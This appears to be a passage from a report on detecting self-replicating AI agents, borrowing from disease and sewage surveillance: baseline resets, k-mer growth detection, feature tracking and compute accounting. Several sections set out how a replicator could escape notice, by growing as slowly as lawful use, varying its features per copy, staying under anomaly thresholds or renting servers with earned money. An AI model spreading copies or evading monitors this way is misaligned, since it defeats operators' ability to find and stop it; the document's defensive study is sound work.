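When operators know the date of a change, they can discard older data and start again. In *Issues in Building a Nursing Home Syndromic Surveillance System with Textmining*, typical weekly counts more than doubled between the first and second years as the system was being introduced, so the researchers left out the first year. *Adapting Syndromic Surveillance Baselines After Public Health Interventions* (2020) found that adjusted baselines reduced false alarms and improved the chance of detecting real threats.

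Every baseline reset leaves a gap in surveillance. C2 needs nine days of new data before it can resume, and the 42-day method needs eight weeks. If a major release disrupted the stream every month, C2 would be unavailable nearly a third of the time, and the 42-day method would never resume. A replicator that doubled every two days could grow more than twentyfold in nine days and become part of the new baseline.

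AI companies could reduce the problem by telling surveillance operators about new agents in advance and releasing them in stages. If a company first gave a new agent to 5% of its customers, the operator could measure how much those customers' activity rose and forecast the effect of the full release. A rise much larger than forecast would then deserve investigation.

### Looking for anything that grows

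A different approach is to track many small counts instead of one total. The Nucleic Acid Observatory Consortium's *A Global Nucleic Acid Observatory for Biodefense and Planetary Health* (2021) proposed this for disease. Laboratories would read the genetic material in sewage and rivers and look for any sequence that was becoming exponentially more common. This is called pathogen-agnostic detection because nobody has to know in advance which pathogen to look for.

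It would work in four steps:

1. A laboratory reads the genetic fragments in each new sample.
2. A computer cuts them into overlapping pieces of about 30 to 40 genetic letters, called k-mers, and counts each distinct piece.
3. It tests whether each piece has begun to grow exponentially relative to common reference genes, which act as a control.
4. It joins growing pieces that overlap into longer sequences, so that scientists can identify the organism.

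The pieces of genetic material from one virus should become more common together, while most of the others stay level. A virus could therefore stand out while it was still a tiny share of all the genetic material in the sewage. The consortium argues that a pathogen could escape detection only if it had no genetic material that the machines could read.

The consortium also proposed "red teams" of inspectors who would secretly release known amounts of harmless foreign DNA or RNA to check whether the system found it. It estimated that an American pilot would cost $700 million a year and a full national system would cost $5 billion to $15 billion.

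The Nucleic Acid Observatory's *NAO Updates, July 2025* (2025) describes the first large test of its software, on 84 billion pairs of readings from one city. The software identified growing sequences and organisms, but so many short sequences were growing exponentially that the team had trouble assembling them. The team concluded that it first needed ways to dismiss more of them, and moved its effort to methods it could use sooner.

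One of its other methods looks for signs of genetic engineering instead of growth. By July 2025 it had examined 892 billion pairs of readings and flagged 413 groups for human review. Most were false positives, and another 43 were engineered but harmless, mainly contamination from other laboratory work.

The group has since changed its name to SecureBio Detection and has had more success with known diseases. SecureBio Detection (2026) reports that it and its partners have detected measles in sewage 21 times, once apparently from a single case among more than a million people. Their fastest result took seven days from sample to notification. AI models now handle the clear-cut flags, cutting human reviewers' work by about 80%. These results show that sequencing can be very sensitive, but measles is a virus the software can already identify.

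### What could replace a genetic sequence?

For agents, the equivalent of a sequence would be any feature that one copy passes to the next. It might be a login key, a passage in the agent's instructions, or the combination of model and harness that newer decoys can identify. EarlyBird similarly tracked repeated bytes in network traffic but did not test for exponential growth.

Monitoring separate streams could be far more sensitive than monitoring a total. Forty extra events would be hard to detect in a total of 20,000, where they amount to 0.3 standard deviations. But if all forty servers had the same login key, and that key had never appeared before last week, an engineer would have reason to investigate.

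Lawful software also spreads by copying. A new version of a popular harness starts with no copies in use and may grow exponentially for weeks, as a replicator would. Agent surveillance would therefore probably have the same problem as the Observatory, which finds too many growing sequences. A public list of new releases would help an operator dismiss harmless growth. So would the agent identifiers that Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose, if lawful agents used them widely.

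Tracking thousands of features would also produce many more false alarms by chance. A provider could reduce them by flagging only cases where several features increase together on the same machines, just as a virus's k-mers increase together as it spreads.

No one appears to have published a test of this kind of growth detection on AI agents. A company could start by counting how many features in its old logs grow exponentially in an ordinary month. If there were thousands, the method would need much better filters before anyone could use it for surveillance.

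### A replicator that grows as slowly as lawful use

A replicator would be hardest to detect by counting if it grew no faster than lawful agent use. If both grew by 10% a month, the ratio between them would stay the same and a trend term would treat the replicator's growth as part of the general rise, so the alarm might never go off.

Such a replicator would double about every seven months and take six years to grow from one copy to 1,000. Faster lawful growth would hide a faster replicator. AI requests to login pages doubled every two months, and a replicator growing at that pace could reach 1,000 copies in 20 months without increasing its share.

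C2 would also respond weakly to a replicator that grew somewhat faster than lawful use. If the replicator's daily flags doubled every month, the number six days ago would have been 87% of today's, and only the remaining 13% would add to the difference that C2 measures.

Tracking separate features would catch some slow replicators, because a feature that doubled every month would eventually stand out from its own history. But an agent might change those features as it spread. Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out that a conventional worm attacks every machine in the same way, so one signature can stop every copy. They expect AI agents to vary their behaviour, stay below the thresholds of anomaly detectors and blend in with lawful agent tools. If every copy looked different, a growth detector would record many features that each appeared once.

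This is a forecast, and the Toronto worm is partial evidence against it. The worm's copies left similar traces across the network, but its designers had not tried to hide it.

Slow growth gives people more time to find a replicator's copies by accident. Suppose that each copy has a 1% chance per month of being found this way, for example by an engineer who is fixing something else. A replicator that doubled every three days would reach 1,000 copies with only one or two such discoveries. One that doubled every month would have about 14, and one that grew by 10% a month about 100. Reports from people are therefore most useful against slow-growing replicators, which a count is most likely to miss, provided that someone recognises the first discovery and tells others.

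### Counting what copies consume

Every copy of an agent uses computing power and electricity that somebody pays for, so a company can look for unapproved copies without relying on past counts. If it rents 400 GPUs and its records of approved work account for 380, it should find out what the other 20 are doing. The expected number comes from those records, so neither slow growth nor a product launch would distort it, as long as the records were up to date.

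The check works best when power is measured at individual servers. Suppose each copy uses one GPU that draws 700 watts. A thousand copies would use 0.7 megawatts, less than 1% of the power of a 100-megawatt data centre, and the operator would hardly notice. But a single copy's 700 watts would be obvious on a server that should be idle at night.

Many owners have no record of normal use to compare with. A company may let its staff run whatever they like on shared GPUs, and a copy could use the spare capacity on a machine that is already busy. An extra ten watts on a home device would add only about a quarter of a kilowatt-hour a day, which few people would notice on their electricity bill.

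An unexpected bill may expose a replicator that steals, but an agent that earned or received money could rent servers and pay for them on time. It would use exactly what it had ordered, and no customer would complain. The provider could discover the agent only by checking who was behind the account.
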